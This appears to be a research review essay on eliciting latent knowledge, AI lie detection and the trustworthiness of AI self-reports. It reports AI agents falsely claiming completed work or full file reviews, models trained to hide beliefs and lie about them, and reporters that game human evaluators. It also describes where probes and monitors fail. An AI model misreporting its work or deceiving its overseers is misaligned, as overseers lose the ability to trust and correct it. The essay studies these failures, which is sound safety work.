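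Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would still show a diamond, so people would approve the plan. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that video correctly without representing the fact that the camera would be filming a picture.

Developers could add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence, including clumsy burglaries and obvious tampering, and hope it would also answer honestly in cases nobody can follow.

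This training could produce a direct translator, which puts what the predictor represents about the diamond into words. It could also produce a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. If people label 10,000 simple cases without a mistake, both reporters match every label, so the labels don't favor either one. The reporters disagree only when a theft fools people, and developers have no correct labels for those cases. Predictable labeling errors favor the simulator. If people mislabel 100 cases in a predictable way, the simulator copies the mistakes and still scores perfectly, while the translator loses points for 100 true answers.

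One remedy is to have staff stage thefts that would fool an observer, then label them correctly. This would penalise a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. Christiano and colleagues reply that the reporter could instead simulate an extremely careful person, who checks for every trick a human could think of. That reporter would still miss a theft that relied on physics nobody knows.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every agent that maximizes the training reward under every change of conditions simulates the evaluator. It also proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. The second result doesn't establish how likely this is, and real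 training isn't indifferent, since it finds some solutions more easily than others.

Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to make training favour a translator over a simulator. Penalising complexity should help, because a translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones, while a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor becomes more detailed, and the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so for a large enough predictor the penalty would favour the simulator.

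*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers penalising inconsistent answers from a reporter, the component trained to answer questions about what a model knows. Given two nearly identical thefts, only one of which leaves a visible clue, a reporter that simulates what a human would believe would report that theft and deny the other. The penalty would make simulation harder, although a reporter could also learn to keep its false answers consistent.

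*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model during training how good each evaluator is, then asking it for the judgment of an ideal evaluator. This could work if the model extrapolates from better evaluators to the truth, but it might extrapolate only to the judgment of a very careful human.

### Whether there is an accurate belief to extract

Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure of the reporter only if the predictor understands the question and knows that the answer is wrong. The problem therefore arises only when the predictor has an accurate belief, and how much a translator would help depends on how often it does.

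In 100 thefts that would fool people, a human simulator would report every time that the diamond was safe. On the convergence view, the predictor has accurate beliefs about nearly all of these thefts, so a translator would reveal nearly all of them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also has a theorem that supports this view. In suitable environments, if an agent has enough evidence to work out a hidden fact, its honest answers are always true above some level of capability.

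On the feedback view, the predictor tracks a theft only if the theft affects something that training measures. A picture that will slip off the camera next week changes later footage, so the predictor has to keep track of it. A fake diamond that no sensor can ever distinguish from the real one changes no measurements, so training wouldn't correct a predictor that lost track of the swap. If 60 of the 100 thefts affect the measurements, a translator might reveal about 60 and be unreliable on the other 40, which people are also least likely to discover in any other way.

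If training distorts a model's beliefs, even a perfect translator could report something false. If developers train a vault system as a whole and reward it for plans people approve of, it might come to overrate the safety of those plans. The translator would then accurately report the predictor's mistaken belief that the diamond was safe. A human simulator would give the same answer, so comparing the two answers would not reveal the error, and someone would have to open the vault to find it.

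Some evidence suggests that models know things they don't say. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work by Mallen and Belrose in which probes recovered correct answers from models whose stated answers were wrong. Similarly, the probe used by Bottman and Oblomkov still separated valid from invalid conclusions after honesty had collapsed. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites another study in which a simple classifier predicted from a model's activations whether its answer was correct, although the model's stated confidence gave almost no indication of this. But researchers could confirm these results only because they already had the correct answers.

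### Searching for consistency

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find a model's knowledge without human labels, which would leave a reporter with no human judgments to imitate. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". It then searches the model's activations for a direction that assigns the statements probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with the lowest average value of

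(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the method from giving every statement a probability of 0.5. On average, the method's answers were about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own.

Properties other than truth can also satisfy this formula. Both terms are again zero if a probe assigns a probability of 1 to statements most people would agree with and 0 to the rest. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that arbitrary features can satisfy the formula. In one experiment, they added a sentence to each film review saying, at random, that someone called Alice thought it was positive or negative. The method then mostly found Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Herrmann and Levinstein objected to the method on similar grounds.

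The same objection applies to the vault example. The conclusions a person would draw from the video are as consistent as the predictor's beliefs, so a search for consistency could find a human simulator even without human labels.

### Probes with labels

Much of the later work uses examples labelled true or false and tries to remove any other difference between the two groups. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* has models answer questions both as themselves and as characters such as a flat-earther. It then places the true and the false answer after the same instruction to be a flat-earther, so that a probe can't succeed by detecting the instruction.

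One earlier probe reads a model's activations as it answers the question "Did you lie?" In Llama 3.3 70B, it ranked true answers above false ones 90% of the time when each answer came after its original instruction, but only 33% of the time when both came after the instruction for the flat-earther or another character. Many probes had partly learned to detect whether an answer obeyed the instruction. When the instruction was to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, for example, most of them scored "[11]" as more truthful than "(13)".

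The researchers trained a new probe on data that included examples in which the model had been told to answer falsely, labelled according to the facts. It correctly ranked answers given under the same character 98% of the time. They expect that other confounders remain. In the newer model Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests for known confounders almost perfectly, but it correctly ranked answers given under the same character only 17% of the time.

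A harder test uses models that have learned to conceal something. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 such models at the UK's AI Security Institute. One believed its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when it translated her sentences into French, but denied knowing her gender when she asked. Because the belief guided the model's behavior on other tasks, its denial was a better example of a lie than a false answer that a model had merely learned to repeat.

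The table shows each detector's median balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. Guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 85% | 52% |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Classifier based on replies to unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

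A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning did better, at 82%. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases in which that reasoning revealed the belief, which gave this method an advantage. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though the detectors might still be useful alongside other evidence.

Their results for models told to lie offer more support for convergence. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all the detectors worked better on more capable models. More capable models may represent the truth more clearly, but the researchers haven't tested whether the trend holds for models trained to lie.

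A model might say "I do not know the answer" to a question about dangerous chemistry whether or not it knows, so a lie and an honest answer can use the same words. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tried to tell such lies from honest denials. They had Claude Opus write 60 questions that a large model can certainly answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded private details of real places. They put the same denial after every question and subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the answerable ones. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two of four models, and narrowly in a third.

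A developer can learn from this that a model knows something, but not what it knows. The method is also far too unreliable for routine monitoring. When Al Zami and colleagues set six detectors to raise false alarms on only 1% of honest answers, none caught as many as half of any model's lies.

### Models that interpret other models

A probe gives a number for one kind of question. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples from tasks that included working out a model's instructions and predicting the text just before or after a passage.

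They then tested the oracles on models with secrets from Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracles identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. For models that followed secret coded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. In the tests by Cywiński and colleagues, however, the most effective technique was to give the model the start of a user's message, such as "The secret is", and have the model finish it. The oracles did at least as well as techniques like this, which don't read a model's internals, on two of three tasks.

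An oracle can also invent answers or give vague ones. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training in four ways but found only marginal gains in capability. They also warn that an oracle may reconstruct the text the other model was reading and answer from that. In the vault example, such an oracle could recover the predicted video from the activations and say what a person would conclude from it, which would make it a human simulator.

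Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced at Anthropic, reduce the reliance on human answers. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation encodes, so the developers judge a description by how accurately the second copy rebuilds the activation. Training rewards a small ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖², where **h** is the activation and **ĥ** is the reconstruction.

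In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions of a small model's activations reveal things the model can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model answered more accurately when given descriptions of a few of its activations than when given the text. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better from the text alone, so greater capability may sometimes close the gap between what a model represents and what it can say.

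The autoencoder's reward doesn't guarantee true descriptions, because a description that repeats the original text can also help rebuild the activation. With longer training, the descriptions became more useful for rebuilding activations but less informative about a book's period. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by using another model to reward true statements and penalise false ones. This works only for statements that model can check, and too much of this training made the descriptions vague.

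A description may also name the wrong state. When an autoencoder describes an activation as a model's belief that it is being tested, researchers can check whether changing the activation changes the model's behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that an activation could pass this check if it registered only that the prompt's wording looked artificial, which is different from a belief about the model's situation.

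### Recovering beliefs from choices

Richens and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable agent's choices encode a world model. They propose recovering that model from the choices and using it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. The method doesn't need activations or human labels, so it would work even on systems whose owners keep their parameters private. It should also become more accurate as agents get better at long tasks, which is when people most need it.

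Richens and colleagues have so far tested their algorithm only in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which has at most 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. A vault that takes 100 yes-or-no facts to describe has about 10³⁰ possible states, so nobody could recover the whole model. They call for algorithms that scale. A practical one would probably have to target a few probabilities that matter, such as the chance that a plan ends with the diamond gone.

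Such an algorithm would also need to know what the agent is trying to achieve. Developers could offer the agent a choice between fetching the diamond from the vault and fetching a similar one from a distant bank. An agent that wants to deliver a real diamond, and believes the one in the vault is gone, will go to the bank. But an agent that only wants to deliver something that looks like a diamond on camera might choose the vault even if it knows a fake is there. Its choice would be evidence about what the camera will show, but an observer could mistake it for evidence that the real diamond is still in the vault.

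The agent must also try to succeed at each task. If it recognised the choices as an attempt to find out what it knows, it could choose badly on purpose. To recover the agent's own beliefs, developers must also assume that it acts consistently on them. The method would then recover false beliefs along with true ones, as a direct translator would.

### When the model lacks the concept

All of these methods are harder to use if the model's concepts differ from people's. Some differences are easy to handle. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, a translator can answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" by checking every point inside the vault. Christiano and colleagues worry more about models whose internal categories match nothing a person would recognise. They also imagine a model that makes long-term predictions about society without representing what any individual believes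 or wants. That model might have no internal state that corresponds to whether voters trust the government.

A probe would give an answer even if the model had no view, because its formula turns any set of activations into a number between 0 and 1. For example, a coding agent that has learned only to pass tests may have no view on whether a program will be easy for people to maintain. If developers fit a probe to engineers' ratings of maintainability, it might detect the program's length instead, which often predicts those ratings. The probe would look accurate until developers tested it on a short program that nobody could understand.

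Defenders of convergence can reply that language models must have human concepts to predict what people write. That is a good reason to think a vault system trained on human text would have the concept of a diamond. But the system might use that concept only to predict what people write, and use quite different concepts to predict what happens in the vault. A reporter could then answer questions about diamonds fluently without using the part of the system that had registered the theft.

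*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* sets this problem aside in its proofs by assuming that the agent and its developers use the same variables. It leaves open what an honest answer would be if nothing in the agent's model corresponded to the question. "I have no belief about that" seems the best candidate, so a good extraction method would need to be able to return it. Developers could test for this with unanswerable questions like those Al Zami and colleagues used. A method that confidently reported a model's beliefs about details nobody recorded would be reporting at least some beliefs the model doesn't have.

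## How far to trust what AI systems say about themselves

Asking a system about itself is much easier than reading its activations or studying its choices. But training seldom includes checks on what a system says about its abilities, its finished work or its reasoning, and raters tend to like hearing that the work went well. The feedback view therefore predicts errors in self-knowledge, and the view that training distorts beliefs predicts that many of these errors will make the system look better than it is.

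### Predicting success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. They asked separate copies of each model how likely the work was to succeed, either before the work began or after reviewing the finished code. They measured how well a copy could tell good work from bad by how often it gave a success a higher probability than a failure, which would be 50% of the time by guessing.

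| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted after review | Successes ranked above failures, before work | Same, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% |

Seeing the finished code didn't help. The differences between the last two columns are too small to be reliable for any one model, but they are all in the same direction. In one task, a copy that had seen the request and the existing program, but no solution, gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know the exact name of a setting without looking it up. A copy that reviewed the code thought it looked sound and gave 82%, but the code failed.

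Self-flattery explains little of this overconfidence. GPT rated its own code 23 points higher than code from another company's model, but Gemini rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own, and both were overconfident about all the code. A model that believes plausible code usually works will overrate code in general, including its own. An agent that chose a plan because it looked best would also overrate that plan, due to the optimizer's curse.

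Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 42 points to 30 for GPT, and from 37 to 24 for Claude. GPT lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad code. A statistical correction based on past results cut the gap to one point, but it couldn't make GPT better at telling good code from bad, so the corrected forecasts would stay fairly close to 35% for most tasks.

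JG argued that a dangerous agent would notice its overconfidence after a few failures and easily correct it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them. A model that accepted a contract learned the result before the next offer. At the ninth contract, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%.

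Nine contracts isn't much experience, and some models did become more careful. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, although its stated probabilities of success fell much less. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. But its confidence may have fallen further than its stated probabilities did, since a model could accept fewer contracts either because it thinks success is less likely or because it values success less.

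All the models made roughly rational decisions given the probabilities they stated. This suggests that much of their overconfidence was sincere, because they acted on it and earned less as a result.

### Whether capability shrinks the error

Barkan and colleagues also asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Within the Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident. The GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. On longer tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 instead became less confident. Its average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. But the estimate fell about as much on tasks where it succeeded as on tasks where it failed, so the later estimates were no better at distinguishing the two.

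*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared a large model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones on command-line tasks for agents. Each model's average prediction is its success rate plus its overconfidence.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average prediction | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 points |

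The models' success rates differ by up to 31 points, but their predictions differ by only nine. GLM-5.2 was less overconfident mainly because it solved more tasks, not because it made lower predictions. On one task from a harder set, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

The models' predictions did partly reflect difficulty. On the harder set, they fell by nearly as much as the success rates, and overconfidence grew only slightly, to 15, 24 and 41 points. But a model can become less overconfident just by succeeding more often, and that improvement may disappear when people give it harder work.

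### Overselling finished work

An agent's claims about what it has already done should be easier to get right, because the record is available to it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code for a payments service, and compared their reports with logs of what they had opened. The agent left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, it explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files. More capable models within a family were no more honest about incomplete reviews. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

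Ryan Greenblatt describes similar behaviour in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from April 2026 based mostly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He once asked an agent to convert a program to a new design. It wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, and presented this as keeping the old versions "for backward compatibility". When asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

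A quick admission like this suggests that the agent didn't firmly believe its first report. But the question may have prompted it to check its work for the first time, or it may have taken the question as a hint that something was wrong. Greenblatt notes that agents sometimes treat a request to look for problems as a sign that there is one, and that one once kept asking him where the problem was when there was none. Researchers could test this by asking the same question after work that really is finished. If the agent admits failure then too, its admissions are weak evidence of what it knew.

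Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. If the agents had simply lost track of what they had read, they should have made most of their false claims when they had missed only a few files. The finding therefore fits indifference or lying better than sincere error.

Other cases look more like honest mistakes. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ensure every database table had the same indexes, which speed up searches. After two tests passed, it announced that all tasks were complete, but its code skipped the indexes for some tables. It may have inferred too much from the tests. Overstated success accounted for 69% of the unfaithful claims in that study.

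To tell lying from indifference, researchers need evidence that the agent represented the truth while it wrote the false report. Avoiding tests might be such evidence. By Good's theorem, an agent that only wanted a working program would have no reason to avoid a free test. Yet Greenblatt finds that agents are reluctant to test whether a whole program works, perhaps because they suspect it doesn't. But he guesses that failed tests brought low rewards in training, which could teach an agent to avoid tests without suspecting anything. He thinks motivated reasoning and confabulation are more likely than deliberate lying.

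Recent results are mixed. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Its later model Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. OpenAI tried to reduce false claims by training a model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues found that the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

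### Explaining their own reasoning

Models can also be wrong about how they reached a correct answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum while another works out its last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

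Training rewarded Claude for correct sums and for explanations like the ones people write, but probably never for explanations that matched its internal process. The explanation could therefore be wrong without being dishonest. In another case, Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no trace of a calculation.

The same problem affects an agent's explanations of its own behavior. When Greenblatt asked an agent why it had stopped early, it said it had been looking for an excuse to finish. He doubts that this answer is much more informative than another AI's guess from reading the transcript.

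### Experiments on introspection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can ever report an internal state correctly. He recorded a model's activations as it prepared to discuss a word such as "bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words. He added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought.

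When Lindsey injected a concept into Claude Opus 4.1's activations at the best layer and strength, the model noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models he tested claimed to notice one. However, models often added details he couldn't verify, such as how the thought felt.

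In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's answer where it made no sense. Claude normally said the word was an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, Claude tended to accept the word as intentional. Its report depended on an internal state, but Lindsey had planted that state, so Claude was still wrong about where the word came from.

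Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models may only be detecting that something is unusual. They used prompts to push four open models toward a concept without editing their activations, and the models still often reported an injection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an internal change still counts as introspection if the change causes the report through an internal route. Either way, a model's report that something has changed deserves more weight than its account of what changed. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites findings that models notice interventions far more reliably than they identify them.

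A model may also deny a change that it has detected. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) found signs in a Qwen model's activations that the model had detected an injected concept, although it denied this in its answers. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

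Training seems to cause some of these denials. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma 3 27B's activations. The model's detection rate for injections then rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. But training also made the reports informative. Before any post-training, the model claimed to notice an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, the ability to tell the difference first appeared after preference training.

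*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a state that affects a model's behaviour but doesn't show up in its reports. Earlier researchers had found a direction in models' activations that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other unpleasant states. With this direction active, Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete a user's photographs instead of turning on a desk lamp in at least 80% of trials, compared with at most 29% under a sadness direction. A probe could distinguish pain from sadness almost perfectly, but the model never named pain in 2,880 trials.

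The direction may not represent pain. When it was active, smaller models wrote words like "guilty" and "worthless" but no words about physical pain, so a model that didn't report pain may have been right. But the unmodified Qwen2.5-32B always answered that nothing had changed, which was false whenever the direction was active.

### Statements about consciousness and welfare

Training makes an AI system's statements about whether it is conscious weaker evidence, whichever answer its developers prefer. Those statements might still seem to be the best evidence available, because nobody knows how to check whether an AI system is conscious.

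Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is conscious. Suppose also that, without any training on the subject, it would say "yes" 60% of the time if it were conscious and 30% if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" would raise the chance to

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.18,

and a "no" would lower it to about 0.06. If developers then train the model to say "no" 99% of the time regardless, both answers leave the chance at 10%. Training it to say "yes" would have the same effect.

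*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) traced how models describe themselves at different stages of training. Fine-tuning made speaking as an AI the default, and preference training then suppressed other claims about having a mind. The paper argues that a self-report is evidence only if its words refer to the model and the state it describes helped cause the report. Leaving the topic of AI minds out of post-training wouldn't make self-reports meet these conditions, because a pretrained model that writes "I am conscious" may just be continuing text in a human voice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one model can play characters that claim consciousness as easily as characters that deny it.

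Checking whether a model believes what it says about itself doesn't establish that the belief is accurate. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked open models more than 100 questions about consciousness and experience. The models consistently denied being sentient, and classifiers that read their activations gave no clear sign that the denials were untruthful. The models may therefore be sincere, but training could have given them both the belief and the answer.

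Developers nevertheless collect these statements. For its welfare assessments, Anthropic interviews its models many times and also examines the emotions they express in training and ordinary use. Its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview added probes for emotions. Claude Mythos 5.1 described its circumstances in mildly positive terms, and its answers were highly consistent. This consistency is weak evidence that they are accurate, because trained answers would be consistent too. The model often said that it might answer positively only because of its training. That doubt is reasonable, but training may have produced it as well, so it doesn't show that the model can inspect its own states.

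Claude Opus 5 gave a higher probability than earlier models did that it is a moral patient, meaning something whose interests matter for their own sake. According to Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 5*, its estimate fell to between 15% and 35% after it received the draft system card and extensive internal documents. Mowshowitz thinks that providing this material unfairly biased the estimate. But a system that can't observe its own experience could reasonably rely on documents, in which case its estimate would be a judgment from outside evidence rather than a report of how it feels.

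### When a self-report deserves weight

A self-report deserves more weight if someone can check it, if the state it describes helps cause the report, and if training hasn't rewarded one answer regardless of the facts.

An outside check can make up for failing the other two conditions. If a log lists the files an agent opened, people don't have to take its word that it read every file. Checking a random sample of reports gives some reason to trust the rest, as long as the agent can't tell which reports people will check.

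Researchers can test whether a system's internal state affects its report by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes, as Lindsey did with injected concepts. A developer could similarly change two results in a coding agent's test output from "pass" to "fail". If the agent still reports that all tests passed, its report doesn't depend on those results.

The file reviews by Smyth and colleagues clearly show the effect of rewards. Agents opened every file in 366 runs, admitted a gap in 152 and hid one in 622. Of the 988 reports that mentioned no gap, 37% came from agents that had opened every file, barely above the 32% for all runs. The admissions were much more informative. In general, a statement that training discourages is better evidence than one it encourages.

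Statements about consciousness currently meet none of these conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions a proposal by Ethan Perez and Robert Long to train models to introspect on questions whose answers a program can check, in the hope that accuracy will carry over to questions nobody can check. Ferrara's results are discouraging. He trained models to report the pain direction and other states perfectly on new tasks, but the skill barely carried over to states they weren't trained on. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that accurate self-reports lagged far behind good decisions in training but then appeared abruptly, with some transfer between tasks.
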